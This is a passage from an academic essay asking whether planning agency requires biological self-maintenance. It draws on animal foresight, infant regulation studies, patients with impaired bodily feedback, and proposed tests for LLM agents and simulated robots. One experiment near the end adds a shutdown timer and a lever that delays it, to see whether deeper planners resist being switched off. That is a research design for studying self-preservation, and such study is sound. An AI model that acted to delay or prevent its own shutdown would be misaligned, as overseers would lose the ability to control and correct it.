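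Tests on other species have had mixed results. In *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) reported a negative result from the procedure that had worked with scrub-jays. Brea and colleagues suspect that six birds were too few to show an effect. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, rats and rhesus macaques appear unable to act against a present need for the sake of a future one, but squirrel monkeys have done so. The monkeys learned to take a smaller helping of a food that made them thirsty when this brought their water back sooner.

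Planning far ahead does seem to require that an animal's immediate needs not determine all its choices. The further ahead an animal plans, the less it can judge from its present state what it will want. People, for example, save for old age before they are old. Some animals can forgo an immediate reward for a while. Crows and ravens will wait several minutes for better food, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*. *Time in mind* describes an experiment in which cuttlefish waited between about 50 and 130 seconds. Those that waited longer also tended to do better when the experimenters reversed a rule the cuttlefish had learned.

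An animal that plans beyond its present needs can still be serving its body. A jay that stored food for tomorrow's breakfast would be providing for a later bodily need, and the homeostatic reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model likewise counts future deviations from the body's set point as well as present ones. A defender of self-maintenance can therefore say that needs supply the goals and that foresight lets the animal act on them ahead of time. It is harder to argue that more urgent needs make an animal a better planner, since urgency, if anything, reduces how far ahead it plans.

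### Survival in the service of reproduction

Suddendorf and Corballis hold that a memory system can be advantageous only by contributing to future survival. Strictly, natural selection favours survival only insofar as it helps the animal or its relatives reproduce. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and die. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, die within weeks of their only mating season because stress hormones ruin their immune systems. Cuttlefish, which provide some of the best evidence of foresight among invertebrates, also usually die soon after breeding.

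None of these animals is a counterexample to the developmental reading, since each maintains itself for nearly all of its life. But they do pose a problem for the argument from norms. If an organism's acts succeed or fail depending on whether they keep it alive, then a salmon swimming upstream to spawn is failing, yet it seems more natural to say that it is succeeding at something else.

Honeybee workers go further. A worker's barbed sting lodges in the skin of a mammal and tears out of the bee, which dies, and most workers never breed at all. Biologists explain such cases by inclusive fitness, which takes account of an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. By the rule that William Hamilton proposed in the 1960s, a gene for helping spreads if

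rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number that its relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings in most animals r is one half, so the help must produce more than two extra nephews or nieces for each offspring the helper forgoes.

Jaeger appeals to relatives in this way to explain self-sacrifice, but the appeal changes what the organism is supposed to be maintaining. Perhaps the self that matters is the colony. A hive maintains itself, since its workers keep the brood warm, build comb and raise replacements for the dead, and a sting helps to protect all of this. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (Stencel, 2026) offers a way to compare such groups with ordinary bodies. The parts of a system have a common interest if whatever raises or lowers the inclusive fitness of some parts does the same for the others. The common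 interest is necessary in a cat, because a nerve cell can't leave and live on its own or join another cat. It is contingent in systems whose parts could leave. Honeybee workers sometimes drift into a neighbouring hive and stay there, so by this test a hive is less tightly integrated than a cat.

Treating the colony as the self makes the sting an act of self-maintenance, but it separates the self from the planner, because a bee does any planning with its own brain while its sting preserves the hive. The bee would then act by a standard that belongs to the colony. If that is enough for agency, a defender of the precondition needs a further reason to deny agency to a machine that works by a company's standards. One possible reason is that a hive and its bees produce each other, whereas a company usually buys its machines. An agent would then have to belong to a self-producing whole, which is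 a weaker requirement than having to produce itself.

For the salmon, one would have to move up again and attribute self-maintenance to the lineage instead of the individual. But a lineage is a series of bodies, each of which makes the next. It has no boundary or metabolism and repairs nothing. If lasting through successive copies counts as self-maintenance, then a family of programs also qualifies when people keep copying the versions that work, and the requirement no longer excludes LLM agents.

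### Natural selection and training

Natural selection can improve an ability only through its effect on survival and reproduction. An animal with excellent foresight and a weak heart may leave no descendants to inherit that foresight. Training can improve a neural network without this restriction, usually by changing one set of numbers slightly at each step to raise a score. No earlier version of the network has to survive. The Sokoban network learned to plan this way.

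In evolution, self-maintenance kept organisms alive long enough for selection to improve them. Power stations and technicians do this for a network in training. Self-maintenance may also have exposed animals to a wide range of problems. An animal has to deal with food, predators, weather and rivals with one brain, and ancestors that coped with all of these may have passed on an ability to handle unfamiliar situations, which a network trained on one game will lack. This would fit the facilitation reading, but engineers can also vary a network's tasks without putting its existence at risk.

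### Signs of agency without a living body

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, makes a different argument from evolutionary history. Throughout human evolution, fluent, responsive communication came only from living bodies, which maintained themselves and could die. Macrine calls this link an "evolutionary invariant" and argues that human minds came to treat such communication as a sign of a living agent. Language models are the first things to produce the full set of signs without the body, so people respond to them as agents even when they know the models are not alive.

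Macrine considers apparent exceptions such as puppets, masks and recorded voices, but the words in each case come from a person, and none of these objects can hold a conversation by itself. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA did draw some people into personal exchanges in the 1960s, though it worked mostly by rephrasing what they typed. Macrine's account is plausible as a historical claim about sustained, open-ended conversation.

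This point concerns what people could infer from conversation, not what planning requires. Until people built aircraft, almost everything heavier than air that flew under its own power was an animal, so anyone who saw something flapping across the sky could safely conclude that it was alive. But life was not a precondition for flight. Macrine does not treat self-maintenance as a precondition for intelligence either. On Macrine's account, a nematode worm generates its own goals with very little intelligence, while a language model has a great deal of intelligence but no goals of its own. Macrine accepts that current conversational models have "computational" agency, which means solving problems in pursuit of a goal, but denies that they have biological agency.

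Macrine also places systems on a scale of levels taken from work on active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of Friston's free energy principle. Language models share the lowest level with thermostats, because their goals and boundaries come from outside. Bacteria are one level up, and mammals and birds, which can plan by considering what might happen, are higher still. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it wrote the line, which is evidence that a language model can plan from the lowest level. The levels are therefore better understood as a classification of how systems are organized than as stages that a system must pass through in order. Macrine leaves open whether models with lasting memory and tools might belong higher up.

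Macrine proposes testing the account with two groups who would use the same language model and be told that it has no inner life. One group would get plain text, and the other a synthetic voice that speaks in the first person. Macrine predicts that both groups would deny that the system has a mind, but that those who heard the voice would confide in it more readily. We could learn something about people from that result, but not what the model can do.

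The account bears on the definitional reading because it could explain the intuition that a real agent must have a living body. If people have this intuition because they never met any other kind of speaker, its strength is not evidence that the concept of agency requires a body. The same history also undermines the opposite intuition, that anything that talks fluently must be somebody.

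## What child development and patients show about regulation and planning

Newborns regulate their bodies, and within a few years they also begin to plan. Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can follow many children and ask whether those who regulate their bodies well at birth later plan better.

### Early regulation and later control

Feldman (2009), in *The Development of Regulatory Functions From Birth to 5 Years*, followed premature infants because they often have trouble with regulation. The study began with 158 infants in an Israeli intensive care unit, and 125 of them completed the last assessment at age five. All came from two-parent, middle-class families, and Feldman excluded infants with severe bleeding in the brain.

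Feldman measured two bodily rhythms in the newborn period, vagal tone and the cycle of sleep and waking. The vagus nerve slows the heart, and its influence varies with each breath, so heart rate rises and falls slightly as the infant breathes. A larger variation means higher vagal tone. For the sleep cycle, observers recorded the infant's state every ten seconds for four hours in the evening. Infants who alternated regularly between sleep and waking scored higher on the second measure than those who shifted irregularly between states.

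Later tests were more behavioural. At three months, the infants faced 17 increasingly unpleasant sights and sounds. At six months, their mothers held the infants' arms and kept a blank face, and at twelve months they left the room. Feldman recorded how the infants calmed or distracted themselves. In the second year, observers rated how well the children kept their attention on a task, and the children had to remember for 20 seconds which of two cups hid a toy.

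At five, the children took four tests of executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and impulses in pursuit of a goal. One test measured planning directly by having the child move three coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement in a set number of moves. Mothers also reported behaviour problems, and an experimenter asked each child not to touch a wrapped present, then left the child alone with it for three minutes.

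The correlations between the earlier measures and the results at five, after allowing for medical risk at birth, were as follows.

| Earlier measure | Executive function | Behaviour problems | Self-restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagal tone, newborn | 0.26 | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Sleep–wake rhythm, newborn | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Emotion regulation, first year | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.26 |
| Attention, second year | 0.45 | −0.27 | 0.29 |

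Based on the squared correlations, vagal tone statistically accounted for about 7 percent of the differences between children in executive function, and the sleep–wake rhythm for about 20 percent. All the measures together, including medical risk, accounted for 42 percent, but for only 14 percent of the differences in behaviour problems or in self-restraint. The sleep–wake rhythm predicted neither.

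These are sizeable links for measurements taken five years apart. Feldman explains them by a hierarchy in which regulation of the body supports regulation of emotion, which supports attention, which supports self-control. A statistical model with only these step-by-step links fitted the data acceptably but not well. It fitted well once Feldman added direct links from the newborn measures to later levels and links among the results at age five. A good fit does not rule out other causal arrangements, which Feldman says researchers should consider.

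The most obvious alternative explanation is that a more mature or healthier brain produces both a steadier rhythm at birth and better control at five. Feldman adjusted for a medical risk score, but that can't capture every difference in brain development. Some parents may also be better both at settling a baby and at teaching a child to wait, and Feldman did not include parents' part in regulation. The correlations are for the combined executive function score, and the planning test was only a quarter of that battery.

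FORRT's replication atlas has one repeat of *The Development of Regulatory Functions From Birth to 5 Years* on record, a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues that it lists as a successful replication and extension. Research on heart regulation more generally has found weaker and less consistent links. *Does heart rate variability predict better executive functioning?* combined 13 correlational studies and found a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences between people. The link was weaker for working memory than for inhibiting a response or switching between rules. Graziano and Derefinko's *Cardiac vagal control and children's adaptive functioning* pooled 44 studies of 4,996 children and found that larger drops in vagal influence on the heart during a challenge went with slightly fewer behavioural, emotional and academic problems.

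For infants, Aldrete-Cortez and Tafoya (2024), in *Cardiac autonomic regulation as a proxy of early neurodevelopment*, found only five studies that met their criteria. These covered 933 infants in total and had mixed results. Some large studies have found no association between resting heart rate variability and self-regulation, including *Rethinking Resting Heart Rate Variability* (Sinichi, Eleftheriou and colleagues, 2025), which looked at adolescents in Colombia, Nepal and South Africa.

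Two studies suggest that other people matter to any link between early vagal regulation and later executive function. Whedon, Perry and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiac Vagal Regulation in Infancy Predicts Executive Function and Social Competence*, studied 297 children and found an indirect link through language. Perhaps babies who settle easily spend more time in conversation, and the language they learn later helps them control their behaviour. Winstone, in a doctoral dissertation, followed 322 children from low-income Mexican American families. The give-and-take between parent and child predicted later executive function, but there was no good evidence that early vagal functioning did.

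Vagal tone is also a doubtful measure of self-maintenance. It shows how strongly the vagus nerve adjusts the heart, and an infant with low vagal tone may stay alive just as well as one with high tone. Feldman's results therefore concern the quality of bodily regulation among infants who all had enough of it to survive with help. They fit the facilitation reading, but provide little evidence about what would happen to a child with no such regulation.

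### Babies and mobiles

Agency may begin long before a child can solve a peg puzzle. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee-Collier and David Rovee tied a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. Three-month-olds in such experiments come to kick three or four times as often, according to *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016). The traditional explanation is that the mobile's movement is a reward, so the baby repeats whatever produces it.

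In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) used motion-capture cameras to record how 16 infants aged three to four months moved around a mobile. At first the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter turned it regardless of what the baby was doing. Next, ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor, so that stronger kicks turned the mobile faster. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

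The babies' foot movement dropped by 34 percent when the experimenter turned the mobile, whereas it should have risen if the moving mobile simply excited them. Once connected to the mobile by ribbons, they moved the foot about 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in their most active minute. This comparison overstates the change, because anyone's most active minute will exceed an ordinary one. But the rate stayed at about 10.3 metres a minute after the ribbons came off, when kicking no longer moved the mobile. Sloan and colleagues think the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it moving again.

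The babies also paused often, typically kicking for about three seconds and then staying still for two or three. The pauses were informative, since a baby that never stopped kicking couldn't tell whether the mobile would have moved anyway.

Sloan and colleagues looked for the steepest rise in each infant's activity to find the moment of discovery. One boy's rate of activity nearly doubled about 95 seconds after he was connected to the mobile. Other infants' activity rose later and more gradually, and the researchers sorted those whose activity had increased enough into three groups. They conclude that agency can emerge as a phase transition, an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system, like water freezing. Here the system includes the baby and the mobile.

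The evidence for an abrupt change is thin. Any record of activity has a steepest point, and 16 infants are too few to establish three types. Physical systems tend to fluctuate more just before a phase transition. Some infants' activity did the same, but in others, including the boy the researchers analysed most closely, the fluctuations shrank. In *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* (Scientific American), Sloan and Kelso themselves mention a girl who doubled her activity without any sign of discovery, so more kicking is evidently not enough to show that a baby knows what its kicks do.

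Psychologists disagree about what would show that a baby understands the effects of its actions. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*. A simulated baby can come to kick more without representing cause and effect, by repeating movements that were followed by a reward. Many researchers therefore look at what happens after the effect stops. A short surge of activity, or extinction burst, could mean that the baby is testing a connection it had understood.

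Brain recordings give this some support. Brain Products' *From Movement to Action* describes a study of brain activity by Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, who conclude that the sense of agency is beginning to emerge at around four months. Only infants whose brains responded to the missing effect also showed a marked burst. Diprossimo and colleagues also looked for a burst in 30 infants aged five to six months, using a toy monkey that imitated their sounds. The infants vocalized more and more while the monkey imitated them. When it stopped, their vocalizations seemed to rise and then fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

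### Does self-maintenance play a part in the discovery?

None of these experimenters varied a bodily need. The mobile gave no milk or warmth, and a baby that failed to move it was no worse off. The infants were alive and had to be calm enough to take part. Another 24 infants in the monkey study became too upset to finish, which suggests that poor regulation can interrupt learning, but not that learning comes from regulation.

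A model by Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, shows how a learner could make the same discovery with no body to maintain. It has four limbs, each of which moves or stays still at every step, and it learns how much the mobile usually moves and how much it moves after each action. The model scores the influence of an action *a* on the mobile's movement *m* as

C = W₂( p(m | a), p(m) )

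where p(m | a) is the distribution of movement after the action, p(m) is the distribution overall, and W₂ measures the distance between them. Suppose the mobile moves by 5 units whenever the connected leg kicks and otherwise not at all, and the leg kicks half the time. The two distributions then differ by 5 units over half their range, so the score is √(0.5 × 25), or about 3.5. For an arm that has no effect, both distributions are the same and the score is 0. The model moves the limbs with higher scores more often.

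Xu and Triesch add a term for surprise, which grows when an outcome is improbable. When the mobile stops responding, surprise jumps and the model kicks the connected leg even more for a while, which reproduces the extinction burst. The model closely matches data from real infants partly because Xu and Triesch chose the weight of the surprise term to produce that match. A better test, which they propose but have not run with infants, would use a mobile that turns by itself and stops when the baby kicks. A learner that simply likes a moving mobile should kick less with the connected leg, but their model kicks more.

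Another simulation, *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025), does include something like a bodily set point. Its simulated infant has a preferred level of activity, predicts the results of its actions, and tends to explore. This simulation also reproduces the classic findings. A set point may well help describe how vigorously real babies kick, but Xu and Triesch's model learns the connection without one.

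A baby who discovers that kicking moves a mobile is not planning either, because the baby need only know what one action does. According to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, infants show early signs of using one thing as a means to another at five or six months, when they select a lever to get an effect. By seven months they will pull a cloth to bring an object within reach, but between 16 and 20 months some children still cannot choose which of several strings to pull to get a toy.

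The mobile experiments also may not show when agency begins. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that newborns a few days old would change the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother's voice. At three or four months, infants who already act toward goals may be gaining the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling something. On the enactive view, a newborn that sucks for milk is already an agent. Experiments with mobiles could not refute that view, because the infants in them already maintain themselves.

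### Who keeps an infant going

The term "self-regulation" overstates what newborns can do. They can't find food, move to a warmer place or stay clean, and they would die within days without help. *Infant Social Withdrawal Behavior* reports that vagal tone is low in the first three months, which makes it harder for an infant's nervous system to regain balance. An upset infant may be in danger if no adult acts for it. In *Coupling between prefrontal brain activity and respiratory sinus arrhythmia*, Nguyen, Hoehl and colleagues (2022) likewise describe infants as depending on their caregivers for regulation during the first years and gaining control partly through social interaction.

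Some of the infants in Feldman's own sample were born 15 weeks early, when a baby cannot keep warm or feed by mouth and often needs help to breathe. They depended largely on incubators, tubes and nurses to stay alive. At five, the children with higher medical risk averaged 91 on executive function and those with lower risk averaged 99, on a test whose average for all children is 100. Early medical trouble may have lowered the first group's scores somewhat. But both groups had learned to plan, even though for weeks neither could have survived without machines.

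In 2018 Shir Atzil and colleagues proposed that infants learn about other people through this dependence. Their account starts from allostasis, which means regulating the body by anticipating its needs before problems arise. A newborn can't manage this alone. Its caregiver feeds, warms and rocks it, and each time its bodily state improves, so the infant has good reason to learn what the caregiver's face, voice and smell predict. Social abilities then develop from this learning. If Atzil and colleagues are right, having bodily needs is important for the mind's development, even when the infant can't meet those needs itself.

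Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed in 2016 that helplessness and intelligence may have evolved together in a loop. Intelligent parents need large brains, babies with large heads have to be born early, which leaves them helpless, and helpless babies need intelligent parents. In their mathematical model, selection can increase brain size and helplessness together, so species with more helpless infants should have more intelligent adults. Piantadosi and Kidd compared groups of primates, using the age of weaning as a measure of helplessness, and found that it predicted intelligence particularly well. This is only a correlation, and late weaning also goes with a long life and a slow childhood. The loop also explains why parents became intelligent, but leaves open whether being helpless makes a child more intelligent.

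Alison Gopnik has suggested that protection from the consequences of failure may help children learn. An adult who experiments with dinner may go hungry, so sticking with what works is usually safer. A child whose parents provide dinner can try things that fail and still eat. Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood lets humans explore widely first and use what they have learned later. Christov-Moore and colleagues predict nearly the opposite for their mortal agents. Both could be partly right, because even protected children get burns and bruises. But Gopnik's argument is a reason to doubt that an agent will learn to plan best when every mistake threatens its survival.

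Birds offer a rough comparison. Megapode chicks, such as those of the Australian brush-turkey, dig themselves out of the nest mound and look after themselves from the first day. Crows hatch naked and blind and depend on their parents for weeks, but on the evidence so far, they grow up to plan better than megapodes.

A defender of the self-maintenance requirement can reasonably reply that infants maintain their own bodies. An infant's cells make proteins and repair their membranes, its kidneys filter its blood, and its body turns milk into tissue. Parents supply the conditions for these processes, much as a pond does for a bacterium, but they don't carry them out. Newborns are therefore not a counterexample to the claim that planning develops only in self-producing systems.

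But the reply changes which activity is supposed to matter. Feldman's correlations concern how well the nervous system regulates the body, which differs between infants. Cellular self-production goes on in every child from conception, so it can't explain why one five-year-old plans better than another, or why planning appears at four years rather than four weeks. Studies of children, like studies of other animals, can't show whether self-production is necessary, because every subject has it.

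### Decisions without bodily feedback

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people who have already learned to plan still need signals from the body. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the body reacts when a person considers an option that turned out badly before. The heart rate may change or the palms may sweat. The brain registers this reaction as a warning, and the person drops the option before working through its consequences in detail.

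Damasio's main evidence came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Some still did well on intelligence tests but lost jobs, money and friends through poor decisions. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reproduced the problem with a card game in which players draw from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but contain fines so large that ten cards lose $250 on average. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their fines are smaller, so ten cards gain $250 on average. In 1997 Bechara's team compared ten healthy people with six patients. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to draw from one. The patients neither sweated beforehand nor avoided the bad decks.

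Players might sweat because they already know which decks are bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. Damage to this part of the brain may also make it harder to change one's mind. The bad decks look best at first, so a player has to reverse an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that patients with this damage played normally when the cards were ordered so that no reversal was needed.

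People with intact brains but weak or missing bodily signals provide a more direct test. In 2001, Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the card game to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which block most feeling from the body below. These patients did about as well as uninjured people. In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, the nerves that adjust blood pressure, sweating and heart rate degenerate. Hannah Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that a small group of people with this disease did no worse at the game than healthy people.

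Other results support Damasio's hypothesis. Bechara and colleagues reported in 1998 that people with peripheral neuropathy, which is damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, made poorer decisions. In a small study of people with epilepsy, electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve slightly improved their choices. Damasio can also explain the results from spinal injury, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and hormones reach the brain through the blood. Under his hypothesis, the brain can also simulate a bodily reaction without producing one. That may be true, but the more the brain can do by simulation, the weaker the case that decisions depend on the body.

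Together, the patients suggest that decision-making can be impaired without impairing bodily regulation, and vice versa. People with ventromedial damage choose badly even though they digest, breathe and keep their temperature steady, while people with autonomic failure choose well in the card game even though they can't keep their blood pressure steady. The game is a modest test of foresight. Players have to learn which decks pay over time but don't have to work out a sequence of steps, so a patient who plays well might still struggle to plan a move to another city.

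These adults also learned to plan before they became ill, so they can't show whether regulation was needed earlier. Children born with a regulatory disorder are more informative. In congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, the brain doesn't control breathing properly during sleep, and a child may need a ventilator every night for life. Learning difficulties are more common in these children, perhaps because some have had too little oxygen, but many attend ordinary schools. A child can evidently learn to plan even when a machine performs a vital part of the body's regulation every night.

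### Why coming first is not enough

Children also grow teeth before they can plan. If early teething predicted good planning, the likely explanation would be that some children mature faster overall. Bodily regulation is a more plausible cause than teething, because a baby that sleeps and feeds well has more time to learn. To find out how much regulation contributes, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on planning.

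Feldman and colleagues came close to doing this with skin-to-skin contact. Mothers of 73 premature infants held them against their chests for an hour a day over two weeks, while 73 similar infants received ordinary incubator care. In the 2014 results, the children who had been held showed better executive function at several ages up to ten, as well as more orderly sleep and stronger vagal regulation. The researchers matched the groups but did not assign infants at random. The contact also made the mothers less anxious and more attentive, so better bodily regulation may not have caused the later benefit. If it did, the result supports the facilitation reading in an unexpected way, because the mother's body did part of the regulating.

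For children, the developmental reading holds only if self-maintenance means the work of cells and organs. The stricter version, that a child must regulate its own body before it can learn to plan, does not fit the cases of premature infants or children on ventilators. These cases don't affect the definitional reading, under which a newborn can count as an agent because its sucking serves its own metabolism, even if it foresees little.

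Evidence from children partly supports the reverse-order reading, in which self-maintenance is a product of planning. Newborns cry and suck long before they can plan, so in humans the first survival behaviour can't be a product of planning. But deliberate self-protection requires foresight. A child who looks both ways before crossing a road because a car could kill her must already be able to anticipate that danger. Most children don't grasp that death is permanent and comes to everyone until they are about five to seven, by which age they can already plan simple tasks.

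## Experiments that could decide between the readings

All animals and children maintain themselves, so researchers cannot compare them with ones that don't. But engineers can build pairs of systems that differ only in whether they maintain themselves, and use them to test the developmental, facilitation and reverse-order readings. These experiments could not refute the definitional reading, because its defenders can accept every fact about how a machine behaves and still decline to call it an agent.

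Definitions can still be more or less useful. Zoologists class whales as mammals, and the class is useful because anyone who learns that an animal is a mammal can predict that it breathes air and suckles its young. The definitional reading would be useful in the same way if, once we knew how well a system plans, learning that it maintains itself helped us predict what else it will do. It might recover better from damage that nobody foresaw, for example, or change what it pursues when its own condition changes. If self-maintenance predicted no such differences, the definition would sort systems by how they came about without helping us predict how they behave.

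### A procedure for testing closure

To answer that question, researchers first need a way to tell which systems maintain themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a procedure with six steps:

1. State what is under study: the phenomenon, its scale and time span, what counts as viable, and where the system's boundary is supposed to lie.
2. Separate the lasting structures, which act as constraints, from the faster processes they channel, and estimate how quickly each constraint decays and returns.
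3. Draw a graph in which arrows show what produces, maintains, repairs or adjusts what, including everything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each constraint and check whether the phenomenon changes as the graph predicts, with controls for general damage.
5. Remove a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way round the loss.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and time spans, and report a profile of the evidence instead of a yes or no.

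The fifth step excludes many trivial loops, such as two files that an LLM agent updates from each other. If someone deletes both, the agent may be unable to restore them.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a Semantic Closure Index, which concerns the parts that turn a signal into an effect. They call these parts interpreters. In a bacterium, the receptors that link a chemical outside the cell to a change in swimming would count. The index is

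SCI = Σ W(i) · internal(i) · functional(i) / Σ W(i)

where W(i) is how much interpreter *i* matters for viability, internal(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter and 0 otherwise, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between signal and effect.

An LLM agent could run an online shop with its memory, power and repairs all supplied from outside. The weights in this table are invented for illustration, and "viable" means the agent keeps running.

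| Interpreter | W(i) | Who maintains it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4 | The developer | 0 |
| Processor | 2 | Data-centre staff | 0 |
| Harness | 2 | Engineers | 0 |
| Memory store | 1 | A database company | 0 |
| Script for checking stock | 1 | The agent, which wrote it and fixes it | 1 |

The index is low, at 1/10, because other people maintain nearly all the parts that use electricity. The table omits electricity itself because it is not an interpreter, and under this theory reliance on outside energy does not count against a system. Plants, for example, rely on sunlight.

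The result depends heavily on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system includes the developer, the engineers and both companies, every interpreter is internal and the index rises to 1. But then the self-maintaining system is a group of firms, and the agent is only one of its parts. Bourrat and Barron's relocation test has a similar weakness. The sixth step at least requires researchers to report how much the result changes with the boundary.

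A second index, for anticipatory modulation, measures whether something inside the system that concerns possible futures helps to explain what it does now. Researchers try to predict the system's actions from its present input, surroundings, history and viability, then try again with the internal variables added:

AMI = (prediction error without the internal variables) − (prediction error with them)

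Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer who ignores the shop agent's written plan predicts its next order with an error of 0.9. If reading the plan cuts the error to 0.3, the index is 0.6. A plan might accompany the actions without guiding them, so López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an intervention. Disrupting the internal variables should impair adaptive action more than equally severe damage elsewhere does. The Sokoban researchers did something close to this when they decoded a network's plan and then altered the plan to change the network's moves.

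The shop agent therefore scores high on anticipation and low on closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson would not call it an agent in the strong biological sense, which requires high scores on both indices and on a third that measures how closely sensing and acting depend on each other. They describe the indices as preliminary and expect machines, cells and groups of cells to have different profiles. Comparing the behaviour of systems that score alike on anticipation but differently on closure would test whether the definition is useful.

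Their measure of learning efficiency would bias such a comparison. It counts an improvement only to the extent that the system stays viable while learning, so a self-maintaining learner would have an advantage by definition.

### Internal coarse-graining

Horibe and Suzuki (2025) base their criterion on how a system simplifies itself. In *Agency at the Interface*'s terms, a system performs internal coarse-graining when it compresses many small-scale details into a few variables of its own, which then constrain what the small parts do. The system can also anticipate its next state, and a mismatch with the actual state can prompt a correction.

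Horibe and Suzuki accept that language models compress their input in this way and that the compressed states drive the models' behavior. They still deny that language models are agents, because engineers chose the objective that shaped those states. They count a bacterium as an agent because its organization serves its own metabolism.

Horibe and Suzuki suggest looking at what happens when the environment changes. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, since warmth usually precedes a shortage of oxygen. When experimenters reversed that relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But this took generations of natural selection, and a neural network can also unlearn a connection when its training data change. Horibe and Suzuki add that even if an observer's model matched a system perfectly, the verdict would depend on how the system's organization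 arose, so their criterion is mainly about origins. They also concede that the available mathematical measures evaluate a system from outside, so a high score cannot show that the variables matter to the system itself.

### Matched training

The other readings are causal claims, so testing them means training systems with and without a need of their own. For the two conditions to differ, the need has to affect the learner's own ability to sense and act. In the foraging example, a forager with 10 units of energy and a courier with 10 credits faced the same calculation. If experimenters trained one network on each, and both restarted after failing, they would be running the same program twice with only the name of the quantity changed.

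One workable design uses simulated robots in a large, varied building, with no human text or human examples in their training. Half the networks control a robot that has to keep its own battery charged. As the charge falls, its camera blurs and its wheels slow down, and the trial ends when the battery is empty. The other half are caretakers. Their robots have unlimited power but must keep a separate pump charged, and the trial ends when the pump stops. The experiment would run as follows:

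1. Build 80 identical networks, 40 for each kind of robot, and give them all the same amount of computation.
2. Pay both groups in the same way, for bringing the charge closer to full, so that rewards come equally often.
3. Match the difficulty. A hand-written planner and a robot that moves at random should each succeed as often with the battery as with the pump.
4. Pair each caretaker with a robot from the battery group and replay that robot's blurring and slowing to the caretaker. Both then work under the same handicaps, but only the battery robot can prevent them by looking after itself.
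5. Train half of each group on regulation first, with a charger always close by, and then on planning, with jobs such as fetching a key from one room to open another. Train the other half in the opposite order.
6. After each stage, test how far ahead the networks plan in buildings they have never seen.
7. Hold every gauge at full, stop paying for charge, and repeat the planning tests.
8. Add a timer that will switch the robot off, sometimes before it can finish its job and sometimes after, and a lever that delays the timer.

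For the planning tests, each building could contain a fork, with a small reward nearby on one branch and a large reward *d* dependent steps away on the other. A network's planning depth is the largest *d* at which it chooses the better branch at least three times in four. The layout has to change every time so that memorized routes don't work, and some values of *d* should exceed any used in training. *DHP* (2025) includes a test of this kind for a learner that divides a route into a tree of subtasks. A version trained on trees of at most 64 basic actions, fewer than a typical run required, did as well as the standard version. The DHP learner had a built-in planning procedure, whereas the networks here would have to develop their own. Experimenters should therefore also look for plans inside the networks and alter those plans, as in Sokoban.

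The readings predict different results.

| Test | Developmental | Facilitation | Reverse-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trained first, before any regulation | No planning in new buildings | Planning develops, but more slowly or less deeply | Planning develops normally |
| Regulation trained first | Battery networks come to plan and caretakers do not | Both plan, but battery networks plan sooner, further or more reliably | No difference in planning |
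| Regulation removed afterwards | Planning lasts if regulation was only a stage, and fails if planning always needs it | Planning lasts but may cope less well with surprises | Planning lasts |
| Timer threatens to switch the robot off | No particular prediction | No particular prediction | Deeper planners pull the lever more, but mainly when the job is unfinished |

The definitional reading has no column because it is compatible with every result. The experiment would test only the developmental reading's narrower claim about open-ended planning, which the Sokoban result did not refute. The building would have to be varied enough for a defender of that reading to accept it as a fair test before seeing the results.

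If planning got worse when the gauges were held at full, the frozen readings themselves might have disrupted the networks. The caretakers control for this, because their gauges are frozen too. Only a larger decline in the battery group than in the caretakers would suggest that planning had depended on self-maintenance.

### Easier lessons, denser rewards and harder worlds

Practice at regulation might help simply because it is an easy introduction to the building. Suppose battery networks reach a planning depth of 12 steps when they learn regulation first and 8 when they learn it second. That looks like evidence for facilitation. But if the caretakers also reach 12 and 8, the order of the lessons made the difference and the battery did not. If the caretakers reach 8 in either order, the advantage belongs to networks that regulate themselves. (All these numbers are invented.)

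Frequent reward is a more serious problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained networks on a small puzzle in which the player fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. Some networks also had three "needs", to see new views, pick things up and open doors, which grew over time and produced a reward when the network relieved them. All 20 networks with these needs learned to solve the puzzle, compared with 11 of the 20 rewarded only for solving it.

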